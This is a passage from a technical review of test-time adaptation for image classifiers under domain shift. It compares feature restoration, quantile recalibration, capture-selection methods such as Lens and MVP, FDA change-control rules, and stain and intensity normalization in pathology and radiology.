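A change in class frequencies causes the opposite problem, a high loss when the extractor is working perfectly. Suppose a feature falls in the upper of two bins for every tumor patch and in the lower for every normal one. If tumors go from half of the patches to a tenth, the histograms are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1), with a divergence of 0.44. *Safe Domain Adaptation for Physics* (2026) found a similar danger with a different alignment method on physics data. When a physical shift and a label shift occurred together, standard adaptation was unsafe at every strength.

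Results on VisDA-C, a benchmark for adapting from computer-generated images to photographs, show the drawback of this. Eastwood and colleagues ran the benchmark once with its original class frequencies and once after dropping and duplicating images to balance the classes.

| Method | Original frequencies | Balanced classes |
|---|---|---|
| AdaBN | 65.2% | 68.7% |
| Feature restoration, all layers at once | 73.7% | 82.8% |
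| BUFR | 72.9% | 83.1% |
| SHOT | 82.9% | 85.0% |

Balancing the target images improved BUFR by ten points and SHOT by two. The remaining gap of 1.9 points may reflect the new features that VisDA-C requires. However, balancing requires labels for the target images, so a hospital without labels couldn't use it.

Starting with the early layers can also be the wrong choice. When the digits in MNIST-C were off-center, as they might be if someone knocked the camera, BUFR left accuracy at about 64.5% and raised the ECE from 25% to 34%. Restoring all layers at once reached 76.7% accuracy. Early layers respond to small patches and can't move a digit back to the middle of the frame. Later layers combine information from different positions, so they are better able to compensate.

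Three features of the experiments make BUFR look easier to use than it would be in practice:

- As with the entropy-based methods, the researchers used labeled target images to choose the learning rate, here from five values between 0.0001 and 1. A hospital without labels might choose worse, and the loss itself is an uncertain guide, as the rotation shows.
- The networks were small, with five layers for characters and a ResNet-18 for photographs and tissue. Only VisDA-C used a larger one, a ResNet-101 pretrained on ImageNet. Pretraining had already made its early layers robust, and the bottom-up order brought almost no benefit.
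- BUFR made many passes over a fixed set of images. It is hard to apply to a continuous stream, because the schedule for unfreezing blocks depends on how many images will arrive. Restoring all layers at once does work in a single pass, with 85.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C compared with Tent's 81.8%.

### Replications and successors

Independent replications of BUFR are hard to find, so the evidence for it comes mainly from the original experiments. Several later methods share its central idea. The closest is adaptive quantile recalibration (AQR), introduced in *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration* (Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues, 2025). AQR uses 10,000 source images to compute and store percentiles for every channel in the layers it adapts. It then replaces each channel's values in a new batch with the source values at the same percentiles, as prediction alignment does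 with a classifier's scores. This matches the whole shape of each channel's distribution to the source without any training.

On ImageNet-C at medium severity, with batches of 512 images, ResNet-50 reached 54.4% accuracy with AQR, compared with 53.1% with new batch statistics. The gain was larger on networks without batch normalization. AQR raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 60.0% to 63.8%, and that of a ResNet-50 with group normalization from 55.7% to 58.1%.

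The extreme percentiles need care because a small batch rarely contains the largest values. When Mehrbod and colleagues simply clipped everything beyond the 1st and 99th percentiles, accuracy fell to about 3%. AQR also keeps the order of values within a channel, so it can't undo a change that reverses the order, as inversion does in the first layer. Retraining the weights can undo such a change. All the tests of AQR used computed corruptions, so its value for a new camera or scanner is unknown.

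Lee, Kim and colleagues, in *FREST*, also describe their method as feature restoration, but it relies on paired images. It labels every pixel of a street scene in fog, rain, snow or darkness, and needs a clear-weather photograph from roughly the same place for each bad-weather one. It learns to separate the effect of the weather from the content of the scene, then moves only the weather-related part of the bad-weather features toward that of the clear-weather ones. These pairs supply information that histograms lack. A laboratory that rescans old slides has much more closely matched pairs, and could train its extractor directly to give both scans the same features, which would resolve even the rotation.

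The most serious doubt is whether the idea extends to models that answer questions about images in text. These models process a long sequence of vectors, called visual tokens, one for each small region of the image, whereas a classifier usually uses one feature vector per image. In *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs*, Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues (2026) matched the mean and variance of every token feature to source values in three such models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Severe corruptions had lowered the models' scores on 765 multiple-choice questions by 8 to 12 points, and the best version of the correction recovered 1.0 to 1.6 of those points.

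The same kind of correction worked well on a simple classifier that used the average of the tokens. Its accuracy at recognizing five types of scene had fallen from 94.5% to 57.6%, and the correction raised it to 84.0%. The correction works better for this classifier than for a language model because a corruption shifts each token differently. If one token's feature rises by 3 and another's falls by 1, the average rises by 1. Subtracting 1 from both repairs the average but leaves each token wrong by 2. These errors cancel in the classifier's average but remain in the individual tokens that a language model uses.

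Piórczyński and colleagues did not test BUFR. They corrected the tokens without retraining the encoder, whereas a retrained encoder could use the rest of the image to repair each token. They trained a small network on pairs of clean and corrupted tokens, which no deployed system would have, and it recovered at most a quarter of the lost accuracy. But the network processed one token at a time, so it is still unclear whether bottom-up retraining would do better in such models.

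## Changing the measurement instead of the model

Replacing normalization statistics, minimizing entropy and restoring features all adapt the model to existing images. An engineer can instead leave the classifier alone and change the image, either by choosing better camera settings or by correcting the picture before classification. Of these remedies, only taking a new picture can add information that the old one lacked.

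### Light the sensor missed

Suppose two parts of a scene send an average of 1,000 and 1,200 photons to their pixels during an exposure. The difference is 200, and its random fluctuation is about √2,200, or 47, so the two parts are easy to tell apart. In an exposure a hundred times shorter, they send an average of 10 and 12 photons. The difference is now 2 and its fluctuation is about 4.7, so the parts are hard to tell apart. Brightening the picture afterwards doesn't help, because it multiplies the difference and the fluctuation by the same factor.

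Retraining the classifier doesn't help either. If *h* is any processing of an image *X*, including a retrained network, then

$$I(Y;\,h(X)) \le I(Y;\,X)$$

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Baek and colleagues make the same point about the camera's own software, whose results the sensor's original signal limits.

The inequality doesn't show how often missing light is the problem, because a picture can contain all the information needed to classify it in a form the classifier wasn't trained on. In their later study, Baek and colleagues tried three test-time adaptation methods on auto-exposure photographs from ImageNet-ES, their collection of pictures of a screen. A ResNet-18 scored 39.2% without adaptation and between 30.7% and 34.2% with it. On the printed pictures of ImageNet-ES-Diverse, adaptation raised accuracy from 13.1% to 20.0%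 at best. Picking a better capture of the same scene worked better on both datasets, giving 73.8% on ImageNet-ES and 34.6% on ImageNet-ES-Diverse. These results don't show how much information the original photographs still hold, which could only be measured by training a classifier on such photographs with labels.

### Models that may not change

Some owners cannot update their model. In *Unsupervised Few-Shot Sample Test-Time Adaptation via Entropy Minimization*, Oprescu (2025) mentions cloud services that return only predictions and networks compiled into a device's firmware. He also argues that changing a certified medical model after deployment invalidates its certification, though this claim is too strong for the United States.

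Under the US Food and Drug Administration's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can include a plan for future changes when it applies to sell a device. The plan should describe the changes, how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and their likely impact. If the agency authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another marketing submission. The legal basis is a 2022 amendment to medical device law, according to Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a transcript of the version that the current guidance replaced. That version covered changes that software makes automatically as well as those that people make.

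*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (Paulsen, Jacobs and Adebowale, 2025), an FDA presentation on the earlier version, includes among its examples retraining on new data and accepting images from new makes or models of an acquisition system, such as a camera or scanner. The manufacturer has to set the acceptance criteria in advance and keep the device within its intended use. A change outside the plan could require a new submission, and a change to the plan generally requires one.

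A vendor could therefore seek authorization to re-estimate normalization statistics for each new scanner and test the result before release. A method that updates weights with every batch would be harder to fit into such a plan, because the FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. As of late 2024, the FDA had not authorized any adaptive AI device, according to an official speaking at a meeting covered by Healthcare Dive. Other countries may follow the American model. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalized principles for such plans.

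The rules may still apply when the weights are frozen. Paulsen and colleagues include changes to a device's inputs, including transformed inputs, among the changes a plan may cover. A manufacturer who adds a color correction in front of an unchanged classifier may need authorization for that change too.

### What the right setting is worth

On ImageNet-ES, ResNet-50 classified 32.2% of the auto-exposure photographs correctly and 80.1% of those taken at the best of 27 manual settings. The 80.1% is an oracle result because Baek and colleagues found the best setting by comparing the classifier's answers with the correct labels of the test images, which a deployed system would not have.

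The score could also be higher, because it uses one setting for every picture. When Baek and colleagues later chose the best setting separately for each picture, ResNet-50 reached 92.4%, compared with 86.0% on the original files. That figure overstates how much the camera settings help, since the classifier gets 27 attempts at each picture and needs only one to succeed. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of being right, at least one would succeed 94% of the time. Real attempts are far from independent, but some of the 92.4% is surely due to this kind of luck.

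A good setting for one subject can be a bad one for another. Fast shutter speeds suited the bright screen but left the prints too dark. Baek and colleagues looked for the single setting with the best average over 12 models and both datasets. With that setting, ResNet-50 scored only 49.5% on the screen photographs and 38.2% on the prints.

The pictures that suit a model can also be hard for people to use. Some pictures taken at the settings where the model was most accurate were so light that a person would struggle to recognize the object, while some taken at the worst settings looked clearer. If a doctor or a security guard has to check the classifier's answer, the camera may need to take a second, ordinary picture for them.

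### Lens: keep the most confident capture

Baek and colleagues propose a method called Lens that chooses a setting without labels. The camera photographs the scene at several settings, the classifier processes every capture, and Lens keeps the one with the highest confidence. If *x_a* is the capture at setting *a* and *p_k* the probability of class *k*, the chosen setting is

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a\; \max_k\; p_k(x_a)$$

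Unlike a quality gate, which can only reject a bad picture, Lens already has other pictures to choose from. The table compares its accuracy with that of auto exposure and the per-picture oracle.

| Model | Pictures | Auto exposure | Lens | Best setting for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Screen | 32.1% | 78.6% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Prints | 17.6% | 43.3% | 63.1% |
| DINOv2-g | Screen | 84.3% | 93.1% | 98.0% |
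| DINOv2-g | Prints | 62.8% | 82.9% | 92.8% |
| Average of 12 models | Screen | 59.8% | 85.6% | 95.4% |
| Average of 12 models | Prints | 34.2% | 59.8% | 77.3% |

Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy on a new device, but Lens can still use it because it only compares captures of the same scene. It doesn't matter if the classifier is overconfident on all of them. Lens fails when a bad capture produces the most confident answer. If a well-exposed picture of a frog gives "frog" at 0.80 and a picture full of glare gives "lamp" at 0.95, Lens chooses the second picture. With two classes, temperature scaling can't fix this because it leaves the order of the captures unchanged. Baek and colleagues attribute the gap between Lens and the oracle to such overconfidence, though the oracle's 27 attempts must account for part of it.

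For ResNet-50 on the screen photographs, Lens did slightly worse than the best fixed setting (78.6% versus 80.1%). A factory whose camera, lamps and products stay the same could therefore label some test pictures, choose one setting and avoid repeated captures. Lens makes more sense where the light or subject varies.

### MVP: let several captures vote

*Measurement Plasticity* introduces a method called MVP, for multi-view physical-prompt, which replaces confidence with a comparison to source features and uses several captures instead of one. It works with CLIP in four steps:

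1. The camera photographs the scene at up to 27 settings, and a program makes 63 randomly cropped or flipped copies of each capture.
2. For each setting, the program takes the 30% of versions with the most confident predictions and averages the mean μ and variance σ² of their features in the first three layers.
3. It keeps the five settings whose averages lie nearest to stored source values, according to the score below.
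4. From the 320 versions at these five settings, it keeps the 3% with the lowest entropy, and each casts one vote for its predicted class.

The score for setting *i*, with *s* marking source values and *L* the number of layers, is

$$S_i = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Bigl(\lVert\mu_{i,l}-\mu_{s,l}\rVert^2 + \lVert\sigma^2_{i,l}-\sigma^2_{s,l}\rVert^2\Bigr)$$

Unlike feature restoration, MVP leaves the network alone and looks for a photograph whose features already match.

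Voting limits the damage from one overconfident mistake. If two versions give "frog" a probability of 0.6 and a third gives "lamp" 0.99, averaging the probabilities picks "lamp" by 0.597 to 0.403, but voting picks "frog". In the tests, voting beat averaging by only 0.05 points on the screen photographs and 0.56 on the prints.

In the main comparison, CLIP scores 82.45% with Lens and 87.85% with MVP on ImageNet-ES. On ImageNet-ES-Diverse, it scores 61.13% with Lens and 67.28% with MVP. The MVP figures come from a version of CLIP with additional learned prompts, which improve its scores on their own. The table lists the two versions separately.

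| Model | Captures used | ImageNet-ES | ImageNet-ES-Diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | Auto exposure | 48.98% | 37.65% |
| Plain CLIP | Lens | 82.45% | 61.13% |
| Plain CLIP | MVP | 84.80% | 64.32% |
| With learned prompts | Auto exposure | 52.57% | 39.47% |
| With learned prompts | Lens | 84.40% | 64.68% |
| With learned prompts | Vote over five random settings | 86.52% | 61.90% |
| With learned prompts | Vote over all 27 settings | 87.25% | 66.37% |
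| With learned prompts | MVP | 87.85% | 67.28% |

In like-for-like comparisons, MVP scored 2.4 to 3.5 points higher than Lens. Most of that gain came from using several captures, since a vote over all 27 settings scored within a point of the full method. The choice of layers mattered much more. Comparing features in all 12 layers instead of the first three cut accuracy on the prints to 18.2%, probably because later layers respond more to what a picture shows than to how the camera recorded it.

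CLIP's training images are not public, so the stored values came from ImageNet, also the source of the test pictures. With values from LAION, a general web collection, plain CLIP scored 82.45% on the screen photographs, the same as with Lens. On the prints it kept a 2.7-point lead.

All these gains are relative to an auto exposure that did unusually badly. On Yuan and colleagues' large prints, a better setting could improve only slightly on auto exposure.

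### The price of repeated captures

The exposure times for all 27 captures add up to 2.41 seconds per scene, with nine captures at a quarter of a second, nine at 1/60 and nine at 1/1,000. This total excludes the time a camera needs to change settings. Baek and colleagues allowed a one-second pause for that when they collected the screen photographs.

Fewer captures can be nearly as good. With six settings spread over the available range, which take about half a second of exposure, MVP scored 86.65% on the screen photographs and 63.79% on the prints. With the 18 shortest exposures, which take a total of 0.16 seconds, it scored 87.70% on the screen photographs but only 55.92% on the prints, which reflect too little light for such short exposures.

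The scene has to stay still between the first capture and the last. A camera on a car at 50 km/h travels 33 meters in 2.41 seconds, so its last capture would show a different stretch of road from its first. *Measurement Plasticity* suggests fixed security cameras, inspection and computer-assisted surgery as uses, although a patient's breathing moves tissue within seconds during surgery. X-ray imaging is also a poor fit because every extra capture exposes the patient to more radiation.

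### Correcting the picture afterwards

The camera settings can't be changed for archived images, so the remaining option is to correct the file. Oprescu keeps the classifier frozen and multiplies all pixel values by one constant, chosen to minimize the entropy of the predictions. If a new camera halves the brightness, a constant of 2 restores it, but the method tended to correct too little. It needs gradients through the model, which a cloud service doesn't provide, but because there is only one constant, a user could try several values instead. Like other entropy methods, it can produce predictions that are confident but wrong.

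Pathology laboratories can correct color more precisely through stain normalization, which uses the physics of absorption. If *I₀* is the light entering the tissue and *I* the light leaving it, the optical density −log₁₀(*I*/*I₀*) is proportional to the amount of stain. With hematoxylin (H) and eosin (E), the density at each pixel is

$$\mathrm{OD} = c_H\,s_H + c_E\,s_E$$

where the vectors *s* describe how strongly each stain absorbs red, green and blue, and the numbers *c* are the amounts. A program estimates the vectors for a new slide, solves for the amounts, and rebuilds the picture with the source laboratory's vectors. It often rescales the amounts as well, so that the darkest areas match. If a new reagent doubles the optical density, halving it restores the old appearance. But nuclei can also be dark because tumor cells contain more DNA, and the same rescaling would make them look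 more normal.

Intensity normalization in radiology carries a similar risk. A common version subtracts a scan's mean brightness and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose healthy tissue has a brightness of 100 and a lesion has a brightness of 200. If the lesion fills 5% of the scan, its normalized value is 4.4. If it fills 20%, the mean and the standard deviation both rise and its normalized value drops to 2.0, so the larger lesion looks fainter.

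Image harmonization removes differences between whole sites or scanners. Hou and Huang cite ComBat, a method first developed for gene measurements, as one that adjusts features in this way. It estimates an offset γ and a spread δ for each site and corrects a measurement *x* to

$$x' = \frac{x-m-\gamma}{\delta} + m$$

where *m* is the value expected for a patient with the same known characteristics, such as age. Suppose one hospital's values are 10 higher than another's, 6 because of its scanner and 4 because its patients are sicker. Unless *m* accounts for the sickness, the method removes all 10. For new, unlabeled images nobody knows the diagnosis, so it can't be part of *m*.

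Generative models can make more complicated corrections. A common design trains one network to turn target images into source-like ones and a second to tell the results from real source images. A third network converts the results back, and the training penalizes any difference from the original. This doesn't require paired images of the same tissue. But it rewards the first network for matching everything about the source collection, including how often disease appears, so if tumors are rarer in the target images, the network may add them. Converting the images back doesn't fully prevent this, because a faint pattern in the altered image may be enough to reconstruct the original.

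A physical reference prevents differences between scanners from being mistaken for differences between patients. A laboratory can scan the same slide of known color patches on both machines and fit the correction to those patches. Because the slide contains no disease, the fitting can't teach the correction to remove signs of disease, but the correction also can't account for changes in the laboratory's staining.

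### Using a slide's own tissue as the reference

In October 2026, Hou and Huang tested a correction that takes its reference from the slide itself. Their method, SlideRuler, corrects feature vectors and leaves the image as it is. To correct one region, it compares the slide's other regions with similar tissue from the source scanner and takes the median difference *a*. A map *ê*, fitted beforehand on slides scanned on several machines, predicts from *a* how far the scanner has moved the region's features *z*. The corrected features are

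$$z^* = z - U\,\hat e(a)$$

where the columns of *U* are the directions in which features change most between scanners. A new slide needs only one scan.

On 48 real slides scanned on five machines, SlideRuler reduced the distance to the source scanner's features by 16% to 39%, depending on the feature extractor and on whether the new scanner had been part of the training. The slide's own tissue contributed only 6% to 9% of this reduction, and most of the benefit remained when Hou and Huang took the reference regions from a different slide on the same scanner. For one of the two extractors, a plain linear map fitted to the rescanned pairs brought the features closer than SlideRuler did (a distance of 9.6, compared with 11.5 for SlideRuler and 18.7 uncorrected). But on a scanner outside the training data, the linear map made 20% of regions clearly worse, compared with 3% for SlideRuler.

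The slides had no clinical grades, so the effect on diagnosis was estimated in a simulation. A classifier graded artificial feature vectors representing tumors, and the correction used simulated benign glands and connective tissue as references. Its grades for the same simulated tumor differed between two scanners 56.7% of the time before correction and 15.7% after. With a classifier already robust to scanner changes, the rate fell from 9.8% to 3.8%.

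Hou and Huang also built a strict acceptance rule, which accepted none of the corrections on the real slides. In the simulation, the rule requires 95% confidence that a correction makes features clearly worse for at most 5% of patients. Reaching that confidence takes at least 52 patients, even with no failures. The real data left only eight slides for validation, and eight successes would still be compatible with a failure rate of 25%. The rule therefore rejected the corrections because the sample was too small, and the rejections are not evidence that the corrections were harmful.

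Passing the rule would not guarantee safety either. In one simulated stress test, the tumors responded to the scanner differently than they had in the training data, while the reference tissue behaved as before. The rule accepted corrections for 80% of the scans, and 27% of the accepted corrections moved the tumor features further from where they should have been.
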